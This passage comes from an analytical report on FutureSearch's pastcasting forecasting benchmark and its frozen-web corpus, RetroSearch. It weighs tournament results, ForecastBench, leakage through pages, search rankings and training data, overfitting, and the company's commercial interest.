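This is good evidence that RetroSearch can stand in for Google on tasks such as finding the number of medical devices recalled in the US. It is weaker evidence about forecasting, which depends more on the latest news. A recall count may appear on many pages, but the news that changes a forecast may appear in only one article, which the collection could have missed.

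Liptay and colleagues make the stronger claim that BTF-2's agents were more accurate than agents with access to the live web. Their Opus 4.6 agent scored 0.131 with saved pages. The best original forecast by Bosse and colleagues, in which Gemini 3.0 Pro read summaries of live research, scored 0.138 on the same questions.

But these forecasts came from different models. When Liptay and colleagues gave the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro the same live research and the same prompt, it scored 0.129, slightly better than Opus using saved pages. The original lead of 0.007 may therefore be due to a better model rather than a better source of information.

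Of the four models in the BTF-2 test, only Opus did much better with saved pages than it did with the live summaries, which came from other agents' research. The results suggest that saved pages are not a serious handicap, but they do not show that agents do better with them than with the live web. To test that, the same agent would have to research the same questions both ways before the outcomes were known.

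Searching the live web after a question has settled can make an agent look far better than it is. *ForecastGym* (2026) compared search results saved while 60 questions were open with results from new searches after they had settled. Forecasts based on the saved results had a Brier score of 0.224. Forecasts based on the later searches, which were limited by date, scored 0.194, 0.137 and 0.080, depending on the search service. The last two scores were significantly better (lower) than 0.224, but the later results often revealed the answer.

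### FutureSearch's own record

FutureSearch also enters its forecaster in live contests. These were its standings in early November 2026:

| Contest | FutureSearch's standing | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| FutureEval, Summer 2026 | 2nd of 284 bots, with 5,784 points | laertes, with 5,803 |
| Metaculus Cup, Summer 2026 | Ahead of the third-placed human, with 1,022 points | laertes, with 1,099 |
| Market Pulse Challenge, Q3 2026 | Ahead of the second-placed human, with 1,363 points | MarcosO, with 1,457 |
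| ForecastBench | 19th of 506 entries, with an index of 67.6 | model-4, with 69.5 |

FutureSearch had reported that its bot was first of 163 partway through the Summer FutureEval season. The bot finished 0.3% behind another bot, laertes, which is too close to show which is better. In the Spring season, FutureSearch's bot came 41st after answering only 51 questions. Metaculus notes that its average score would have put it in the top five, though luck has more influence on an average over so few questions.

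The company also enters MiniBench, a series of two-week bot contests on Metaculus. Its bot won three of the 11 contests that started between June 1 and October 19, 2026, and came second in two. Its median place was fourth, and its lowest was 17th of 407, in the most recent and largest contest.

According to FutureSearch, the bot in these tournaments is essentially the same system as the ensemble that leads BTF-3. Its live results therefore suggest that the BTF-3 score reflects real forecasting skill. However, the ensemble competes against single models on BTF-3, while many of its tournament rivals are specialized forecasting systems like itself. The BTF-3 leaderboard does not include Laertes or the bots that led FutureEval in Spring, so leading it does not show that FutureSearch has the best forecaster available.

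Bots and humans answer the same questions in the Metaculus Cup, so their results can be compared. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places in the Summer Cup on August 22. De Neufville works with Preseen, which competes with FutureSearch and whose bot came third in the Spring Cup. These contests are open to the public, so beating most of the people in them is a different test from beating a team of Pros.

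### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, is a live benchmark made up entirely of yes/no questions. According to Metaculus, half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the other half from databases of things like armed conflicts and share prices. Forecasts are scored on a Brier Index adjusted for question difficulty. Epoch AI says a perfect forecaster would score 100 and an uninformed guess would score 50.

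The benchmark also includes forecasts from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. According to de Neufville, the institute announced in July 2026 that the best AI agents had probably reached parity with them, meaning that the data showed no clear difference between the two. FutureSearch says its own bot is ahead of the median superforecaster.

A high rank on ForecastBench is weaker evidence of independent skill than a high rank in FutureEval. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, models on the tournament leaderboard receive the current market forecast for each market question, so they can do well by copying it. *The Copier Line* found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they were given, and that none demonstrably beat it.

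Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the choice of questions. Some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be settled from a database, and Good Judgment argues that they are unlike its clients' questions about new geopolitical situations and emerging risks. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. The distinction still matters for comparisons with BTF because about a third of BTF-2's questions concern regulation and government policy, and another 11% concern international security and diplomacy.

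ForecastBench scores from different dates are also hard to compare. *The Copier Line* reports that the superforecasters' published index fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their underlying score did not change.

### Whether models rank in the same order

Metaculus ranks single models by giving its own bots the same prompt and varying the model. This ranking would be a more direct check on BTF, but none of its twelve best models appears on the BTF-3 leaderboard or in the main BTF-2 comparison, so it cannot be used to check the BTF order. In Spring 2026, GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort came first among these bots with an average peer score of 11.3, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 8.9, GPT-5.2 with 8.6 and o3 with 8.5. Their intervals overlap widely.

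GPT-5.4 came third of four on BTF-2, but there is weak, indirect evidence from Metaculus's Spring survey that the benchmark may underrate it. Of the ten highest-placed bot makers who answered, nine used GPT-5.4, and using it was the strongest predictor of a bot's score. However, the association was not statistically significant, and the survey asked about bots that combine several forecasts, so it is little guide to how GPT-5.4 would do alone.

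Combining forecasts improves scores in both the benchmark and live tournaments, up to a point. In the Spring tournament, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, although Metaculus cautions that the differences between these small teams are noisy. Larger teams did worse as weaker bots joined.

The live results also support FutureSearch's finding that the software around a model can matter. Metaculus's own bots, which mostly do one round of research and follow a simple prompt, reached the top ten in every season before Spring 2026, when the best of them came 18th.

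The evidence on research is harder to reconcile. Opus led BTF-2 largely because it found better information, but when Metaculus ran eleven bots with the same model and different search set-ups, no search provider was clearly best. The results may differ because Opus could base each new search on what it had already read, which most of Metaculus's bots could not do.

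## What could make the scores misleading

A pastcasting score is only meaningful if no information from after the anchor date reaches the agent. That information can leak through the web pages the agent reads, the order of its search results, or the model's training data. The scores could also be misleading if, for example, a team tunes its forecaster to the benchmark.

### Leakage through web pages

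The best evidence on leaking pages comes from El Lahib and colleagues' audit of Google's date filter. For each of the 393 questions, they collected about 100 pages that had passed the filter, and a language model rated each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (reveals the answer). For 71% of the questions, at least one page had major leakage (a rating of 3 or 4), and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo's date filter did worse, at 81% and 55%.

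The leaks had four main causes:

- Publishers update old pages. A missile database from 2017 included launches up to 2023.
- Sidebars show recent news. A 2016 article had a box of related stories, one of which reported a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.
- Some pages have the wrong date. One page gave 2020 as its last update but mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023.
- Omissions can be revealing. A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran up to 2025 did not mention a war, which implied that there had not been one.

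El Lahib and colleagues then had an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, forecast 93 yes/no questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages rated 3 or 4. The gap probably overstates how much leaking pages would help on an ordinary test, because all 93 questions had a page that revealed the answer, and the model read the leaking pages with no clean ones mixed in.

*ForecastGym*, which found that later searches improved Brier scores, also measured how often the search results revealed the outcome. Even with date filters, the results practically stated the outcome for 43% of the 60 questions with the search service Serper, 60% with Tavily and 92% with Exa. The true rates may be somewhat lower, because the model that judged the results also flagged 10% of questions in the live snapshot, mostly due to false alarms or facts that were already public.

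Both studies support using frozen pages instead of date filters, but neither measured leakage in BTF. RetroSearch also uses Serper, but only to find saved pages. FutureSearch says saving the pages in advance means "guaranteeing no leakage of the future", and this does prevent all four kinds of leak listed above, as long as FutureSearch saves each page before the anchor date.

Saved pages can reveal an answer if they include news from after the start of the period a question covers. The period for the Nigerian strike question began on October 15, but the agent read news from October 21. If the union had called a new strike in between, the saved pages could have reported it. Liptay and colleagues removed questions that were misleading because of mismatches between when they wrote the question, saved the pages and resolved it.

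### Leakage through search rankings

RetroSearch shows the agent old pages in the order of a live Google search, so the ranking reflects today's web. For example, an article linking the Brazilian recycling bill to COP30 might have attracted little attention before the vote. If other sites linked to it afterwards, Google might now rank it near the top. The agent could then infer from its rank that the article mattered, even though its text contains nothing new.

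Current rankings could also make an agent's task harder. Articles written after the vote may now displace earlier ones in Google's results. RetroSearch removes the later articles, so the agent may get a shorter list that lacks an article Google would have ranked highly before the vote.

In their paper on Deep Research Bench, Bosse and colleagues assumed this effect was minimal and took no steps against it, though they planned to study it later. That assumption was safer for Deep Research Bench than it is for forecasting, because most Deep Research Bench tasks involve finding existing information. In a later post on backtesting, FutureSearch itself argued that date-limited Google searches leak too much, partly through which results they return, and that even a slight hint of the future invalidates a test.

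Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, object to RetroSearch's live ranking for the same reason. Their benchmark, FABench, has 287 questions and an archive whose search rankings use only documents from before the question date.

FABench gives a rough idea of how much the ranking could matter. Eight models forecast the questions once with the archive and once with live web search, where another model screened out pages containing later information. All eight did better with the live web, by about 0.003 to 0.012 on the Brier scale, which is similar in size to many gaps on the BTF-3 leaderboard. Today's rankings may have contributed, but the live web also covers more sites, and some leaks may have passed the screening. The ranking effect could therefore be much smaller than these differences.

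Wang and colleagues also point out that the same query can return different results in different runs. This weakens FutureSearch's claim that BTF is repeatable and that every new agent faces the same information environment as earlier ones, because only the saved pages stay the same. The BTF-3 agents ran between June and August 2026, and Google's results may have changed during that time. Comparing agents question by question does not remove this difference.

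Average scores may still be fairly stable. Two runs of the Opus 4.6 agent on BTF-2 both scored 0.130, but if they took place close together, they show little about changes over several months. In *ForecastGym*, switching between four search services changed one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, while four models using the same service differed by at most 0.027. Google's results probably change much less over a few months than they differ from another service's, but the gaps between leading BTF agents are also much smaller.

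FutureSearch could reduce the problem with data it already has. Every agent on the BTF-3 leaderboard forecast one group of about 600 questions within the same ten days, and FutureSearch uses this group to compare costs. Comparing accuracy on the same group would leave less time for Google's results to change, but the confidence intervals would be wider.

### Leakage through training

A frozen corpus cannot remove what a model learned during training. BTF-2 covers October to December 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7's training data runs to January 2026. Liptay and colleagues wrote in their draft that they had verified leakage and could not evaluate the model. The published paper is more cautious, saying that the model's forecasts appeared to use later knowledge. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not reliably work. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave models explicit time limits on four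 kinds of task, including stock prediction, and found that the models often used knowledge from after those limits anyway.

The problem could also affect BTF-3, whose anchor dates are in late April and May 2026. FutureSearch lists these training cutoffs:

| End of training data | Model |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 5 |
| April 2026 | GPT-6 Astra |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 |
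| Probably November 2025 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
| Probably July 2025 | GLM-5.3 |
| Probably June 2025 | GLM-5.3-Flash |

Meta and Z.ai do not publish cutoffs for the last three models, so FutureSearch estimated them by asking the models about events with known dates. It did not rely on the models' own answers about their cutoffs, which were wrong by months for two models and never included a date for the third.

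The main concern is Opus 5, whose training data may include the first weeks after some anchor dates. Only questions that resolved early are at risk, because data that ends in May cannot contain an outcome from July. FutureSearch ran four checks before publishing the model's score.

FutureSearch first asked Opus 5 to choose the winners of five events in May 2026, including the Kentucky Derby and the Eurovision Song Contest. The model got all five wrong and also missed the winner of the Masters golf tournament in April. FutureSearch concludes that the model's recall fades around March. This test would probably detect a model that knew May's news well, but with only five questions, a model that could recall the winners of 45% of such events would still miss all five about 5% of the time. Opus 5 might also have learned something about an event without being able to name the winner.

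FutureSearch then checked whether Opus 5's lead over the other models varied with when questions resolved. Leaked outcomes should help most on questions that resolved close to the end of the training data, but Opus 5's lead was smaller on questions that resolved within days of late May than on those that resolved six weeks later. This is the strongest of the four checks because it uses the benchmark questions themselves and could reveal even partial knowledge of outcomes. However, FutureSearch gives no figures for it, and early and late questions may differ in other ways.

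The third check was for suspicious confidence. Opus 5 gave fewer forecasts of at least 98% certainty than most of the other models, and it was never nearly certain and correct on a question where all the others disagreed. It is therefore unlikely to have memorized many answers, but this check could miss weaker hints that improve forecasts without making them nearly certain. If a hint raised the forecast for an event that then happened from 60% to 75%, the Brier score for that question would improve from 0.160 to 0.063. If this happened on one question in ten, the average score would improve by 0.010, almost as much as Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.8.

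Finally, FutureSearch read the research behind Opus 5's largest wins. Every important source predated the anchor date and was available to all the models, and a sample of Opus 5's searches contained no terms that became relevant only later. Most of the wins were forecasts that something would not happen by a deadline. This is some evidence against leakage, because news mostly reports things that happened, so memorized news would more likely produce surprising Yes forecasts. This review could still miss leakage, because a model may not write down everything that influenced its answer.

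*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) proposes a more systematic way to audit written reasoning. The method splits the reasoning into individual claims, classifies each by whether its date can be verified, and estimates how much each contributed to the forecast. This could show whether a later fact changed the answer or was only mentioned, but it also can't detect knowledge that is missing from the written reasoning.

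Another useful check would be to have Opus 5 forecast without search tools. Wang and colleagues did this with their eight models, and the best scored only slightly better than always answering 50% would have, which suggests that none knew many of the outcomes. FutureSearch does not list such a test among its checks.

Even if Opus 5 knew no outcomes, it had more recent background knowledge. FutureSearch says it cannot rule out that familiarity with news from spring 2026 helped the model search more effectively. The same advantage could affect the whole leaderboard, because the models' knowledge cutoffs span 11 months. It also affects FutureSearch's ensemble, which includes Opus 5.

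Among the eight single models, those with later cutoffs tend to have better pooled scores (rank correlation 0.86). Newer models are usually more capable too, so the correlation does not show how much the cutoff itself matters. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 have the same cutoff, but their scores differ by 0.010, so other differences also matter.

Recent knowledge is a fair advantage, since it would also help on live questions. But companies release models some time after their training data ends, so a model answering live questions always has a gap between that date and the questions. Opus 5 had almost no gap on BTF-3, so its score may be better than it would be on live questions, even without any leaked outcomes.

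Each edition stops being a valid test of forecasting once models' training cutoffs pass the dates its questions resolved. FutureSearch also publishes the questions and answers for BTF-2, so later models could learn the answers directly from it. Wildman and colleagues planned for this from the start, describing BTF as a "living benchmark" with regular new questions. FutureSearch has to save web pages while those questions are still open. FABench can create a new set after its questions resolve by using an existing news archive, but that archive contains only what others happened to collect.

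### Tuning to the test

A team that keeps testing changes on the same questions will sometimes keep one that scored better only by luck. Suppose it tries 20 changes that make no real difference, and each measured difference has a standard error of 0.0015, which matches the ±0.003 interval FutureSearch reported for its ensemble's lead over Opus 4.8. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 changes will appear to improve the score by about 0.003 on average, compared with the ensemble's lead of 0.005 over Opus 5. Versions of the same forecaster usually make similar errors, which would reduce the false gain, but trying more changes would increase it.

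FutureSearch acknowledges that a team can overfit a benchmark it uses for development. Liptay and colleagues say overfitting may partly explain the ensemble's better accuracy and calibration on BTF-2. A new edition helps because the ensemble has not been run on its questions before, but this protection weakens once the team starts testing changes on them, as FutureSearch now does with BTF-3.

The BTF-2 harness may also affect the single models' scores. FutureSearch tuned it on Deep Research Bench, and its instructions and time limits may suit some models better than others.

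### FutureSearch's commercial interest

FutureSearch writes the questions, resolves them, saves the web pages, runs the agents and publishes a leaderboard on which its own product ranks first. It also calls its forecaster "empirically validated" when marketing its forecasts to decision makers.

 

All five people who wrote the BTF-2 paper work for the company, yet the paper says they have no competing interests to disclose.

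None of this shows that the scores are wrong, and outsiders can check some of them. The BTF-2 dataset includes the ensemble's forecasts and the outcomes, so anyone can recalculate the ensemble's Brier score. Readers can also see that FutureSearch's counts of Yes and No outcomes add up to 1,412, five fewer than the number of questions. But outsiders cannot reproduce the ensemble's forecasts, because FutureSearch keeps its methods private. They also have to ask the company for access to RetroSearch.

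Epoch AI also lists BTF-3 results, but it takes them from FutureSearch's website. Its listing is therefore not an independent confirmation.

### The choice of questions and pages

BTF-2 includes groups of questions about the same subjects, such as diplomacy over the war in Gaza, Iran's nuclear program and COP30. A single surprise could affect many of them at once. If questions come in groups of m, and the differences between two agents' scores have a correlation of ρ within each group, n questions provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

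n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For example, if the questions came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, BTF-2's 1,417 questions would give only as much information as about 787 independent ones, and the confidence intervals should be 34% wider. The real correlation is unknown. FutureSearch's method resamples questions one at a time, so its intervals do not account for correlation between questions.

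Each edition also covers only a few months. Most BTF-2 questions resolved No, which rewards agents that doubt things will happen on time. Such agents might do worse in a period with more sudden change. The scores depend on the mix of topics too. On FABench, the models did far better on health questions than on culture or weather questions, where on average they did no better than always answering 50%.

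Missing pages probably make agents look worse than they would on the live web. In FABench, adding live search to the news archive helped most on questions about technology, health and culture. Wang and colleagues suggest that the deciding information on these subjects is often on company and regulator websites, which a news archive may not include. BTF collects pages for each question, so it may have fewer gaps, but any that remain could hide the advantage of an agent that searches well.

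BTF is also a weak test of how well agents estimate very small probabilities, because the Brier score hardly distinguishes between them. FutureSearch gives the example of 3% and 0.3%, which differ tenfold. That difference could matter a great deal to an insurer, whose expected cost of covering a $1 million loss would be $30,000 at 3% and $3,000 at 0.3%. FutureSearch plans to include more questions about unlikely events in future editions.

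### Tournaments as the final test

FutureSearch responds to doubts about its benchmark mainly by treating outside tournaments as the "test of record". It says they "leave no room for grading our own work", since other organizations write the questions and score the forecasts. Neither leakage nor overfitting to BTF can explain the ensemble's good results in those tournaments.

Tournaments are less useful for checking small differences. FutureSearch distrusts comparisons based on a few dozen questions, and says that a season of a few hundred is only slightly better. Even on 300 BTF-3 questions, the interval would be about ±0.007, which is wider than the ensemble's lead over Opus 5. FutureSearch's tournament entries also test its own forecaster, so they cannot confirm the order of the other models on the leaderboard.
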